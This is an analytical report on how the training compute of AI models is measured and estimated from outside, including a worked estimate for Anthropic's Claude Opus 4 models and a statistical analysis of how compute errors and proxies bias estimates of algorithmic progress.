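Meta reports that it chose the size of its largest model by training a series of small ones, using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP for each. A hundred runs at the top of that range would have used less than 3% as much compute as the final run. Developers also run other types of experiments, which could use much more compute.

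### How closely the two methods agree

Epoch AI applied both methods to a few models with enough published detail, and the results differed by a factor of 1.7 at most. This agreement is reassuring, but models documented well enough for both methods are probably also the ones whose compute is easiest to estimate.

Morand, Ligozat and Névéol (2024), in *How Green Can AI Be?*, made a larger comparison using Epoch AI's data on notable models. For each model, they divided the recorded training compute by the chip's peak speed to get the GPU-hours that training would have taken at 100% utilisation. They then compared this with the reported training time multiplied by the number of chips. Across 87 models, a regression on the logarithms had a slope of 1.00 and explained 98% of the variation. This slope means that reported GPU-hours rose in proportion to those calculated for 100% utilisation, so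 utilisation didn't change systematically with the size of the run. Average utilisation was about 27%, which is probably a little low because they used each chip's fastest rate even for models that may have trained in a slower number format.

The 98% is less impressive than it seems because training runs differ in size by many orders of magnitude, so errors of a factor of two barely reduce it. Morand and colleagues also removed anomalies from their initial set of 106 models. For some of these, the compute figure described a base model, while the hours described only its fine-tuning. For others, Epoch AI had used the wrong peak speed to calculate the compute, which shows that some of the compute figures came from the hardware method. Such figures will agree with the reported hours almost by construction.

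Epoch AI's own error ranges are much wider than these comparisons suggest. Each record can carry one of three confidence labels, which Epoch AI defines as 90% intervals:

| Label | True value lies within | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | a factor of 3 | The developer reported the figure, or only utilisation had to be assumed |
| Likely | a factor of 10 | An important detail is ambiguous |
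| Speculative | a factor of 31 | Training time and hardware are themselves estimates |

The medical language model MedBERT, for example, has the "Likely" label. Its developers trained it for a week on one V100 chip but didn't report the number format, which could change the result by a factor of four. A model can still have the "Confident" label if its utilisation is a guess, because the usual range, 30% to 50%, spans only a factor of 1.7.

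The label describes the least certain of three values: training compute, parameter count and dataset size. If a model has a precise compute figure but a vague dataset size, its label therefore understates how certain the compute figure is. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that a later update redefined the labels in terms of 90% intervals, so studies that used older downloads can't assume that this definition applies.

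When Morand and colleagues downloaded the data in July 2024, 386 notable models had a compute figure. Of these records, 116 were labeled "Confident", 65 "Likely" and 36 "Speculative", and the other 169 had no confidence label. Keeping only the "Confident" records would have removed 70% of the sample.

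## How reliable are outside estimates for models whose developers disclose little?

Both methods in the previous section need facts that closed developers don't disclose. Outsiders have to estimate compute from what they can see, such as a company's data centres and spending, and its models' prices, speed and benchmark scores. Developers seldom confirm or correct these estimates, but in December 2026 Anthropic revealed that public estimates for its Claude models had typically been too high.

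### Clusters and spending

If a developer doesn't say how many chips trained a model, an outsider can start from the power capacity of the data centre where the training probably took place, which is often the only published figure. An H100 chip with its share of the surrounding equipment draws about 1.5 kilowatts, so a 150-megawatt site can run about 100,000 of them. Three months of training on all of them at 40% utilisation in the BF16 number format would use about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is closer to an upper limit for the site than an estimate for the model, because outsiders rarely know whether the run used every chip or how long it lasted.

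Estimates for a whole company also depend on who uses its chips, which is unclear. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (an H100-equivalent is hardware with the computing power of one H100). The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other AI products. Worldwide chip sales don't help much in estimating a lab's compute either, because OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI.

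A developer's total spending also gives very little information about the compute used to train any one model, since most of the money could have gone on serving customers, experiments or other training runs. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. If an hour on one H100 costs $2 and utilisation is 40%, a dollar buys about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and $10 billion buys 7 × 10²⁷. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use only 1.4% of that.

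A breakdown of the spending narrows the range somewhat. Epoch AI has separated research compute from other compute for Anthropic and two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai, although for Anthropic it had to rely on press reports of the company's projections. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. But even an exact figure for research would cover every experiment and every model in development.

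The cost of a single training run is much more useful. In 2025, Anthropic contacted Ethan Mollick, a professor who had written about its model Claude Sonnet 3.7, to say that the model would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025). At $2 per H100-hour, $30 million buys about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost around $140 million. Both parts of Anthropic's correction are consistent, and an outside estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP would have been about five times too high. That factor depends on the assumed hourly price and on taking "a few tens of millions" to mean $30 million.

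### Price and serving speed

Developers publish what they charge for their models, usually per million tokens. They charge separately for input, which the model reads, and output, which it writes. Reading one token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the cost of input gives an idea of the model's size:

$$N \approx \frac{\text{price per token} \times (1 - \text{margin}) \times \text{FLOP per dollar}}{2}$$

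Here N is the number of active parameters, and the margin is the share of the price that remains after paying for the compute. To get from size to training compute, the outsider also has to assume a number of training tokens per active parameter, r. The number of training tokens is then rN, so the 6ND formula becomes:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times rN = 6rN^2$$

Because N is squared, small errors in the margin turn into large errors in compute. If an outsider assumes a margin of 90% on input and the true margin is 80%, the true cost and N are both double the outsider's estimates, and training compute is four times the estimate.

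The margin on a particular model is hard to find out. The headline of Latent Space's *Anthropic files for $2T IPO in 2 weeks* gives a margin of 85%, but a company's margin can average over many models and products. Prices also change for reasons unrelated to size. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.0 and $5 for Opus 4.5, which also generates text faster. Opus 4.5 could easily be a smaller model, or it could be the same size and run on better chips.

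The ratio r is even less certain. A developer who wants the best model for a fixed amount of training compute will choose one value, but a developer who expects heavy use may choose a much higher one, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to serve. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 39 tokens per parameter, and Trinity Large, the mixture-of-experts model from the previous section, on about 1,300 per active parameter. An outsider who knew a model's active parameter count exactly, but not which of these two ratios applied, would be unsure of its training compute by a factor of 34.

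A model's output speed is mostly evidence about its memory use, because the chips have to read the model's parameters and a stored record of the conversation to write each token. Epoch AI lists a rack of NVIDIA's GB200 chips as holding 13.4 terabytes and reading 576 terabytes per second. If a model on such a rack writes 60 tokens per second for each user, the chips can read at most 9.6 terabytes per token. At one byte per parameter, this would limit the model to 9.6 trillion total parameters.

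However, many systems predict several tokens ahead and check them all in one pass, a technique called speculative decoding. If the system accepts an average of three tokens per pass, the chips have time to read 28.8 terabytes per pass, which is more than the rack can hold. The observed speed then can't rule out any model that would fit on the rack. Epoch AI warns that its serving calculations depend on the number format, the speculative decoding settings and the choice of model. It also notes that little is known about the design of closed frontier models, so it used an open model, Kimi K2.6.

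### An estimate for Claude Opus 4

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, combined several of these clues to estimate the training compute of Anthropic's Opus 4 models. He guessed that Opus 4.8 (2026) was built on the same pretraining run as Opus 4.0 (2025). His estimate is worth following in full because he stated every assumption and later revised the estimate in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

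Nesov started with chips. In December 2024, Anthropic announced data centres that would have five times the computing power it had used to train its current leading models. He guessed that this meant about 400,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, which are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, so a fifth would be 50,000 H100s. (It isn't certain that the announcement referred to Opus 4, which Anthropic hadn't released yet.) He assumed that Anthropic trained in FP8, an 8-bit number format in which an H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, twice its speed in BF16. Three months of training at 40% utilisation then gives:

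$$50{,}000 \times (2 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.4 \times (7.8 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds}) \approx 3 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

To get the size of the model, Nesov assumed that Anthropic had chosen the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, meaning the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. Meta's experiments for Llama 3 pointed to about 40 tokens per parameter for a dense model. Nesov tripled this to 120 for a mixture-of-experts model that uses an eighth of its parameters for each token. Solving the earlier equation for N gives:

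$$N = \sqrt{\frac{3 \times 10^{26}}{6 \times 120}} \approx 6.5 \times 10^{11}$$

This is 650 billion active parameters, which at 120 tokens each means 78 trillion training tokens.

Nesov then used the price of Opus 4.8 to check whether that size was plausible. A model with 650 billion active parameters needs 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to read a million tokens. At 60% utilisation, that takes 0.46 hours on a Trainium 2 chip. He priced the chip at $1.23 an hour, so the compute costs $0.57, while Anthropic charges $5. He estimated that writing a million tokens costs $9, against a price of $25. Most tokens in real use are input, and most of those repeat earlier requests, so they need little computation and Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for them. Allowing for this, he calculated an overall margin of 83–84%. The research firm SemiAnalysis had put the margin on Opus 4.8 at over 80%, so the size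 seemed plausible.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many took "considerably less". The figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to a clarification that backslashN cites.

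Kaplan gave no totals for individual models, so outsiders still have to guess which ones are below the threshold and by how much. Nesov thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below it, and possibly Opus 5.0 too, while the larger Mythos and Fable models may well be above it. If he is right about Opus, his estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ was at least three times too high.

He first thought that Opus 4 might have used a quarter of the compute and half the active parameters. But a model that small would be so cheap to serve that he would have had to lower his assumed serving utilisation to about 30% to match the reported margins. He instead made smaller changes to several assumptions. The table lists the training tokens and compute that these assumptions imply.

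| | Original estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, in H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Number format in training | FP8 | BF16 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Utilisation in serving | 60–70% | about 40% |

The revised estimate is as consistent as the old one. In BF16, 25,000 H100s running for three months at 40% utilisation perform 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the 7.3 × 10²⁵ calculated from parameters and tokens. The revised estimate also fits the price about as well. If Anthropic serves the model in FP8, reading a million tokens costs $0.59 instead of $0.57, because the lower utilisation slightly outweighs the smaller size. Writing tokens becomes more expensive, which lowers the overall margin to 76–80%, but the estimate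 is too rough to rule out a margin in that range.

The price was therefore weak evidence for the original size estimate. Two models whose training compute differs by a factor of four would have sold at the same price with similar margins, and an outsider can't observe the serving utilisation that separates them. Anthropic did not confirm any of the new values in the table. Nesov picked them so that the total would be below 10²⁶, and if Opus 4 is one of the models that took considerably less, his estimate is still too high.

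Number format also complicates estimates, because an operation counts as one FLOP in either FP8 or BF16, although FP8 is less precise and takes an H100 half as long. A developer who switches from BF16 to FP8 can therefore double its FLOP total without using more chips or time. Nesov couldn't tell which format Anthropic's figure refers to.

Nesov cut his forecast for the training compute of Anthropic's next larger model from 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁷. That is a factor of four, about as much as frontier training compute grows in a year. The correction for Sonnet 3.7 was also downward. Two corrections for one company's models can't establish that estimates for recent models are generally too high, but if they are, studies that rely on them will understate algorithmic progress.

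Our World in Data estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was trained with about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than nine times Anthropic's ceiling for most of its models. Part of the gap is probably real. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025, and Astra is more comparable to Anthropic's largest models than to its typical ones. (Nesov's working assumption for Fable 5.0 is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.) But if outsiders overestimated Astra by the same factor as Nesov may have overestimated Opus, its true figure would be about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI hasn't published anything that would confirm either figure.

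### Benchmark scores

When there are no useful clues about chips or prices, a researcher can impute training compute from benchmark scores, as Epoch AI has done for some closed models. The researcher first fits a line to models with known compute, using one benchmark or a combined measure such as the capability score of Ho and colleagues, which works like a chess rating:

$$\text{score} = a + b \cdot \log_{10}(C)$$

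Then the researcher runs the equation backwards for a model with a known score and unknown compute:

$$\log_{10}(\hat{C}) = \frac{\text{score} - a}{b}$$

A researcher can estimate a closed model's training compute from its performance, using a line fitted to other models whose compute is known. The estimate is reasonable if the closed model turns compute into performance as efficiently as those models do. This is a problem for studies of algorithmic progress, because they are meant to test that assumption.

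Suppose that a closed developer has better methods, so that its model scores e points higher than the others would at the same compute. The imputed figure is then:

$$\log_{10}(\hat{C}) = \log_{10}(C) + \frac{e}{b}$$

If ten times the compute adds 10 points to a model's score and the developer's methods add 6, the compute imputed from the score will be about four times (10^0.6) the true figure. In a regression that uses this figure, the model will appear to perform exactly as well as its compute predicts, because the researcher has already counted the developer's 6-point advantage as compute.

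Imputing compute hides progress over time in the same way. Suppose the true gain at fixed compute is 5 points a year, and the researcher fits the line to models from the first year. Two years later, better methods have added 10 points, so the imputed compute of a new model is ten times too high. If the researcher imputes compute for half of the new models and knows it for the rest, the average gain at fixed compute appears to be 2.5 points a year instead of 5 (with b held at 10). Measured algorithmic progress falls from a factor of 3.2 a year to 1.8. If the researcher imputes compute for all the new models, there appears to be no progress.

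Adding the release date to the imputation equation only partly solves the problem, because the equation then assumes that closed developers improved at the same rate as the developers who published their compute, most of whom release open models. The imputed values will match that rate however fast the closed developers improved. They also make the sample look larger than it is, so the confidence interval around the estimate will be too narrow unless the researcher corrects for it.

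Outside estimates can also be too low when a developer is inefficient, which makes its models look more efficient than they are. Overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out if closed developers were on average about as efficient as open ones. But leading closed developers are probably more efficient, because they have large research budgets and strong reasons to keep their best methods secret. Kaplan's statement that outsiders typically overestimated the compute of Claude models is consistent with this, whichever method the outsiders used.

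Reinforcement learning makes outside estimates even less reliable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. An equation fitted to models with little reinforcement learning would attribute the whole 22-point gain to more training compute.

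For estimating algorithmic progress, it is better to leave a model's training compute missing than to impute it from the score that the regression is meant to explain. Imputed figures are more defensible for other purposes. If a regulator wants to know roughly how many models have passed some compute threshold, a fourfold error won't matter for most models.

### What a single total leaves out

Even an exact total from the developer would be harder to interpret than it was a few years ago, because developers now use compute in several ways to improve a model. Epoch AI describes its totals as the unweighted sum of pretraining and post-training compute, though this doesn't quite match its database documentation, which records fine-tuning in a separate column. An unweighted sum counts an operation in reinforcement learning the same as one in pretraining, although their effects can be very different.

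Epoch AI's best guess in 2025 was that OpenAI built o1, an early reasoning model, on GPT-4o and that its reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. At its high setting, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, compared with 50%. If ten times the compute adds 10 points, a 10% increase adds only 0.4 points, so a regression would attribute nearly all of the gain to something other than compute.

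It is partly right to count gains from reinforcement learning as algorithmic progress, since this literature's definition includes better ways to train a model. But a study that records only total training compute can't distinguish progress that came from adopting reinforcement learning, from using more of it, and from better pretraining methods. That would require separate compute figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning, which developers rarely publish.

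The share of training compute used for reinforcement learning has been changing quickly. Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining its base model. Over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71%. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. It also estimated that reasoning training could soon account for most training compute.

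Those figures are now out of date, and the growth rate can't have lasted. Even the slower rate, tenfold every five months, would multiply reinforcement learning compute by about 60,000 in two years. If total compute grew 25-fold over those two years and reinforcement learning started at 10% of pretraining, it could have grown at most 275-fold, and only by replacing pretraining entirely. Newer evidence on reinforcement learning's share of compute is indirect. For most of the Claude models released in 2026, pretraining and reinforcement learning together took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which limits the size of both but doesn't show the split between them.

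Counting operations is also more complicated for reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model processes existing text, but in reinforcement learning it first generates its own attempts at a problem and then trains on some or all of them. Generation takes about 2 operations per active parameter per token, and training takes about 6. If the developer discards three-quarters of the attempts, each token kept requires about 8 operations per active parameter for generation, compared with 6 for training. An outsider who applied 6ND to the tokens in the final training data would miss more than half of the total.

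Some developers also train separate reward models to judge the attempts. Epoch AI points out that compute-based regulations don't account for the resources used to build these models, even though reinforcement learning depends on the quality of their feedback.

Distillation can cause much larger errors. A small "student" model learns to imitate the detailed outputs of a larger "teacher", and often performs much better than it would if trained on text alone. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. A researcher who recorded only the student's compute would conclude that the methods had become about 30 times more efficient, even though the student could not have existed without the teacher. Adding the teacher's full training compute would overcount if the teacher is also a product or was used to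 train several students.

Distillation is now common among leading developers. Meta, for example, trained the small and medium-sized Llama 4 models with help from a larger one called Behemoth. Distillation might affect how to read Anthropic's ceiling. Nesov thinks Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If so, Opus 4.8's own training could have stayed under 10²⁶ FLOP because some of its abilities came from the compute used to train Mythos 5.

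A model can also learn from text that another model has written. Microsoft used about 25% as much compute to generate training data for phi-4 with GPT-4o as Epoch AI counts in phi-4's pretraining budget. Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case, but developers also use models to filter data, rewrite it and build practice environments, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2. Epoch AI excludes synthetic data generation from its totals, while the EU AI Act includes it, so a regulator's total for a model can be higher than a researcher's.

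Some of o1's improvement over GPT-4o came from inference compute, which isn't part of a training total. Tools such as web search or a coding environment can raise scores further, and OpenAI's o3 performed significantly better with them than without. Researchers can partly account for these effects by comparing models at similar settings and recording those settings. But if they impute training compute from scores, their estimate for o3 will be higher when it has tools, although its training was the same.

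## What happens to a regression when compute is left out, mismeasured or replaced by a proxy?

Simple algebra predicts how gaps and errors in the compute data change an estimate of algorithmic progress. Take the earlier example, in which ten times the compute adds 10 points to a score (b = 10), better methods add 5 points a year (g = 5), and algorithmic progress is therefore a factor of 3.2 a year. Suppose also that training compute grows 4.2 times a year, as Epoch AI found at the frontier since 2018. Two equations then describe the data:

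$$\text{score} = a + b\,x + g\,t + \varepsilon \qquad\qquad x = c + k\,t + u$$

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of compute, t is the release year, and k is the growth rate of compute, 0.62 orders of magnitude a year. The term u is a model's distance above or below the compute trend, and ε covers everything else that affects its score.

### Leaving compute out

Putting the second equation into the first shows what a regression of scores on release year alone will find:

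$$\text{score} = (a + bc) + (g + bk)\,t + (bu + \varepsilon)$$

The slope on the year is g + bk, or 5 + 10 × 0.62 = 11.2 points a year instead of 5. The extra 6.2 points are omitted-variable bias, which is the effect of the missing variable multiplied by its trend over time. Dufour (2002), in *Specification errors in linear regression models*, derives the general formula and shows that there is no bias if the missing variable has no effect on the outcome or is unrelated to the variables in the regression. Neither condition holds for compute, which affects the outcome and rises over time.

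A researcher who knows b from another source can still divide 11.2 by b to get 1.12 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 13. This is the annual growth of effective compute, the product of a factor of 3.2 from methods and 4.2 from compute. The figure of 11.2 alone can't be used to separate the two.

Tamay Besiroglu's master's dissertation at Cambridge, *Are models getting harder to find?* (2020), examines how much progress each researcher produces, using 93 benchmarks. According to *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, from What's New Under the Sun, Besiroglu measured research effort by counting the unique authors who published in each field. In computer vision, with 56 measures of performance, effort grew by an order of magnitude but progress did not speed up, so improvement per researcher fell. Results were similar for language processing and machine learning on graphs. That account mentions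 no adjustment for hardware.

Without an adjustment for compute, gains from faster chips and larger training runs are counted as the work of researchers. Suppose scores rise by 11.2 points a year while the number of researchers grows tenfold. Productivity, measured as points per researcher, appears to fall to a tenth of its initial level. If methods supplied all 11.2 points at the start but only 5 at the end, productivity really fell to less than a twentieth. Leaving compute out would therefore understate the decline, provided that compute's share of the gains grew. The finding that productivity fell would still hold, but the same omission would undermine a regression meant to measure the pace of algorithmic progress itself.

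### Random errors in the compute figures

Now suppose every model has a compute figure, but the figures contain random errors. True compute varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 0.8 orders of magnitude. The error, e, has a standard deviation of 0.4 orders of magnitude, so 90% of the figures are within a factor of 4.5 of the true value.

A researcher can find the coefficient on compute in two steps. The first is to remove the time trend from both the scores and the recorded compute, which leaves bu + ε and u + e. The second is to regress one remainder on the other. The slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the recorded figures:

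$$b^{*} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(u+e,\; bu+\varepsilon)}{\operatorname{Var}(u+e)} = b \cdot \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_e^2} = 10 \times \frac{0.64}{0.64+0.16} = 8$$

A fifth of the variation in recorded compute is noise, which has no effect on how well a model performs, so the coefficient shrinks, an effect economists call attenuation.

The slope on the year changes too. Random errors leave the average growth of recorded compute at 0.62, and scores still rise by 11.2 points a year in total, so whatever compute no longer explains ends up in the time slope:

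$$g^{*} = g + (b - b^{*})\,k = 5 + 2 \times 0.62 = 6.24$$

The ratio g\*/b\* is 0.78 orders of magnitude, so apparent algorithmic progress is a factor of 6 a year instead of 3.2. The error has raised the numerator and lowered the denominator. *Adding a Variable Measured with Error to a Regression Only Partially Controls* (2019) can be used to explain the time slope. A noisy control moves the estimate only part of the way from its uncontrolled value to the correct one, and the fraction is signal divided by signal plus noise. Here the fraction is 0.8, so the slope moves four-fifths of the way from 11.2 to 5, which gives 6.24.

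Random errors in the benchmark scores do much less harm than random errors in compute, because they only add to ε and make the slope estimate less precise. Errors in compute bias the slope, and adding more models doesn't remove the bias. *Simulation to understand measurement error in regression* (2024) plots both cases with simulated data, and the slope changes only when the error is in the explanatory variable.

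Epoch AI's confidence labels help show how serious this is for real data. They give 90% intervals, which imply standard deviations if the errors are normally distributed. The table shows the result the regression would give if every model in the sample had the same label.

| Compute figures | Standard deviation of error | b\* | g\* | Apparent algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3.2 times a year |
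| All "Confident" | 0.29 | 8.8 | 5.7 | 4.4 times a year |
| All "Likely" | 0.61 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 14 times a year |
| All "Speculative" | 0.91 | 4.4 | 8.5 | 87 times a year |

These results depend on the spread of 0.8, because the signal is only the variation in compute that the release date doesn't explain. In a sample spread evenly over ten years, the recorded figures in the main example would have a correlation of 0.98 with true compute, but most of that correlation would come from the trend that both series share, which doesn't help separate the effect of compute from that of time.

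A narrower sample increases the bias. If a study includes only frontier models, and their compute varies around the trend by just 0.4 orders of magnitude, half of the remaining variation in measured compute is noise. The coefficient falls to 5, and apparent progress rises to a factor of 42 a year.

Extra control variables can have the same effect. *On Omitted Variable Bias and Measurement Error in Returns to Schooling Estimates* discusses this problem in estimates of how much a year of education raises wages. Controls for family background may remove some omitted-variable bias but can also increase the bias from errors in the schooling data. In a compute regression, controls for the developer remove real differences in compute between companies and leave the errors in place. If these controls explain half of the variance of u, the coefficient in the main example falls from 8 to 6.7, and apparent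 progress rises from 6x to 11.5x a year. The controls may still be worth having, since some developers have better methods.

Attenuation also makes unreliable the popular check of adding a control to see whether the coefficient of interest moves. *Poorly Measured Confounders* (2023) explains that a noisy control often removes little of the bias, so the coefficient barely moves even when the control matters a great deal. With "Speculative" figures, adding compute lowers the time slope from 11.2 to 8.5, so a researcher might conclude that compute explains only a quarter of progress, when the true share is more than half. Putting the noisy variable on the left-hand side is safer because error does less damage there. Regressing recorded compute on release date gives the correct growth of 0.62 and shows that compute is too closely tied to time to ignore.

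The 20% attenuation in the main example is not extreme. The economist Jerry Hausman cites a review by David Card that found attenuation of 25 to 33% in many estimates of the return to schooling.

### What makes a good proxy?

When there is no compute figure at all, a researcher may use a proxy, p, such as a model's size or price. Its relation to compute can be written as:

$$p = \rho\,x + d\,t + e$$

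Here ρ is how much the proxy rises, in its own units, when compute rises by one order of magnitude, and d is any drift over time that compute doesn't explain. A good proxy satisfies three conditions, which *On the Robustness of Coefficient Estimates to the Inclusion of Proxy Variables* (Bollinger and Minier, 2015) formally separates.

One condition is that the proxy tracks compute closely, so that e is small compared with ρu. Otherwise its coefficient is attenuated, as just described. The correlation must be high among models of the same date, not just over the whole sample.

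The relation also has to be stable over time, so that d is zero. With ρ = 1, the time slope becomes:

$$g^{*} = g + bk - b^{*}(k + d)$$

When parameter count is the proxy for compute, changes in the number of tokens per parameter can make the two grow at different rates. Suppose the proxy grows by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year less than compute but has no random error. The time slope is then 7 instead of 5, and algorithmic progress appears to be 5 times a year. Adding the random error from the main example raises this apparent rate to 9.5 times a year.

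Finally, the proxy should have no link to performance except through compute. Price may well fail this condition, because developers can charge more for a better model whatever it cost to train. If other factors, ε, vary by 6 points, and each extra point raises a price-based compute estimate by 0.05 orders of magnitude, or 12%, then b\* is 11.2 and g\* is 4.2. Measured progress falls to 2.4 times a year because the proxy captures some of the effect of better methods. This bias is in the opposite direction to attenuation, so a proxy that fails several conditions could give the right answer by luck.

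Even a proxy that meets all the conditions leaves a problem of scale. If it rises by half an order of magnitude for every tenfold increase in compute, the regression gives the correct g of 5 but a b\* of 20. The ratio g/b\* is then 0.25, or a factor of 1.8 a year, which measures savings in the proxy rather than in compute. Bollinger and Minier show that the coefficients on the other variables don't depend on ρ, but the coefficient on the unobserved variable is known only up to this scaling factor. A study of algorithmic progress needs the ratio of g to the coefficient on compute, so it also needs some models with known compute to estimate ρ.

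Sometimes a researcher knows only the range that a model's training compute falls in, such as between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Carson (1983), in *On the Use of Ordinal and Dummy Explanatory Variables*, shows that ranked categories are also error-prone proxies, whether a researcher enters them as a single rank or as a set of yes-or-no variables. He found no general reason to prefer one form over the other.

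### Is a poor proxy better than none?

Two short papers in the July 1972 issue of *Econometrica*, McCallum's *Relative Asymptotic Bias from Errors of Omission and Measurement* and Wickens's *A Note on the Use of Proxy Variables*, argued that a poor proxy is better than none because it leaves less bias in the coefficients on the other variables. In the formulas above, leaving compute out biases the time slope by bk, while using a proxy that has only random error biases it by (b − b\*)k. Since b\* always lies between zero and b, a terrible proxy adds no bias, though it leaves almost all of the bias from omitting compute.

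In a small sample, precision matters as well as bias, and adding a variable makes the other estimates less precise. Aigner (1974), in *MSE dominance of least squares with errors-of-observation*, compared using a proxy with omitting the variable by mean squared error, which combines bias and imprecision. Carson reports that the proxy was better except in a limited range of circumstances. With several hundred models, bias is usually the larger problem, so this exception seems unlikely to matter much here.

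The more damaging objection concerns errors that aren't random, and Frost (1979) returned to the debate in *Proxy variables and specification bias*. The 1972 result requires the proxy's error to be unrelated to the other variables, which here means it can't drift over time. Carson notes that if the proxy also depends directly on another variable in the regression, the sizes and signs of several covariances matter. Price is again an example, since Anthropic cut it for Opus 4.5. Suppose a proxy falls by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year while compute rises by 0.62, and that b\* is 8. The time slope is then 11.2 + 8 × 0.2 = 12.8, which is further from the truth than the 11.2 from leaving compute out.

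Even when the errors are random, the 1972 guarantee covers only g, whereas algorithmic progress depends on g/b. When all the figures are "Likely", the regression gives progress of 14 times a year. Ignoring compute and dividing the time slope by the correct b would give 13 times a year, which is slightly closer to the true value.

If a good value of b is available from elsewhere, it is better to subtract b times the recorded compute from each score and regress the result on the year. Random errors don't affect the trend in recorded compute, so the slope is 11.2 − 10 × 0.62 = 5, the right answer. This is one reason to estimate b within model families, as Ho, Denain and colleagues did, though any error in b causes an error in the slope.

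Bollinger and Minier prove that including every available proxy in the same regression gives the least bias in the other coefficients, as long as each proxy meets their conditions. Using two independent estimates of compute, each with an error of 0.4, lowers apparent progress from 6 to 4.4 times a year. The gain is smaller if the estimates share errors, as they would if both relied on the same rumour about a company's chips.

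Researchers more often try proxies one at a time and call a result robust if it hardly changes. Bollinger and Minier show that this is a poor test, because each proxy leaves a bias in the same direction. Five noisy measures of compute could all lead to an estimate of 6 times a year when the true rate is 3.2. In their study of economic growth across countries, Bollinger and Minier measured education by literacy and by enrolment in primary and secondary school. When they used all three measures together, they could no longer distinguish the effect of investment from zero, while population growth had a clear effect, contrary to earlier robustness tests.

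### Best guesses and multiple imputation

Filling in each missing compute figure with the most accurate guess can distort the regression that follows, as van Buuren (2026) shows in *Predicting missing values*. He simulated samples of 1,000 observations, deleted half of the values of one variable, and predicted them from two others. He then regressed one of those two variables on the completed one. The slope should have been 0.33 but came out at 0.57. In data with stronger relationships, it was 1.04 instead of 0.88.

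Best guesses cause this problem because they all lie exactly on the prediction line, while real values scatter around it. Van Buuren's remedy is to add a random draw from that scatter to each guess, which gave slopes of 0.32 and 0.88.

The choice of predictors matters as much as the random draw. In the running example, suppose that half of the compute figures are missing at random and that other factors again vary by 6 points. The known figures are exact. Four ways of filling the gaps give these results in a large sample:

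| Value entered for each missing figure | b\* | g\* | Algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess from release date | 10 | 5 | 3.2 times a year |
| Random draw based on release date | 5 | 8.1 | 42 times a year |
| Best guess from release date and score | 12.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 times a year |
| Random draw based on release date and score | 10 | 5 | 3.2 times a year |

The draws in the second row are especially troublesome. They have the right spread but no relation to the scores, so they act as pure measurement error. In the third row, the guesses follow the scores too closely, which overstates the effect of compute. A draw based on both the date and the score avoids both problems. The best guess from the date alone also works here, but only because it places every model with missing compute on the compute trend, where the model doesn't help separate the effect of compute from that of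 time.

A single set of random draws has a further defect, which is that the researcher treats invented figures as known. Multiple imputation deals with this. The researcher creates, say, 20 completed datasets with different draws, runs the regression on each, and averages the coefficients. Donald Rubin's standard formula for the variance of the average is:

$$T = W + \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{m}\right)B$$

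W is the average variance within a dataset, B is the variance of the estimates between datasets, and m is the number of datasets. If the standard error of g is 0.5 points within each dataset and the 20 estimates have a standard deviation of 0.4, the total standard error is about 0.65. The coefficients of the imputation equation are also uncertain, so a proper procedure draws new ones for each dataset.

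Researchers can't choose between these methods by checking which one predicts missing values best. In van Buuren's simulations, random draws gave the right slopes even though their mean squared error was twice that of best guesses.

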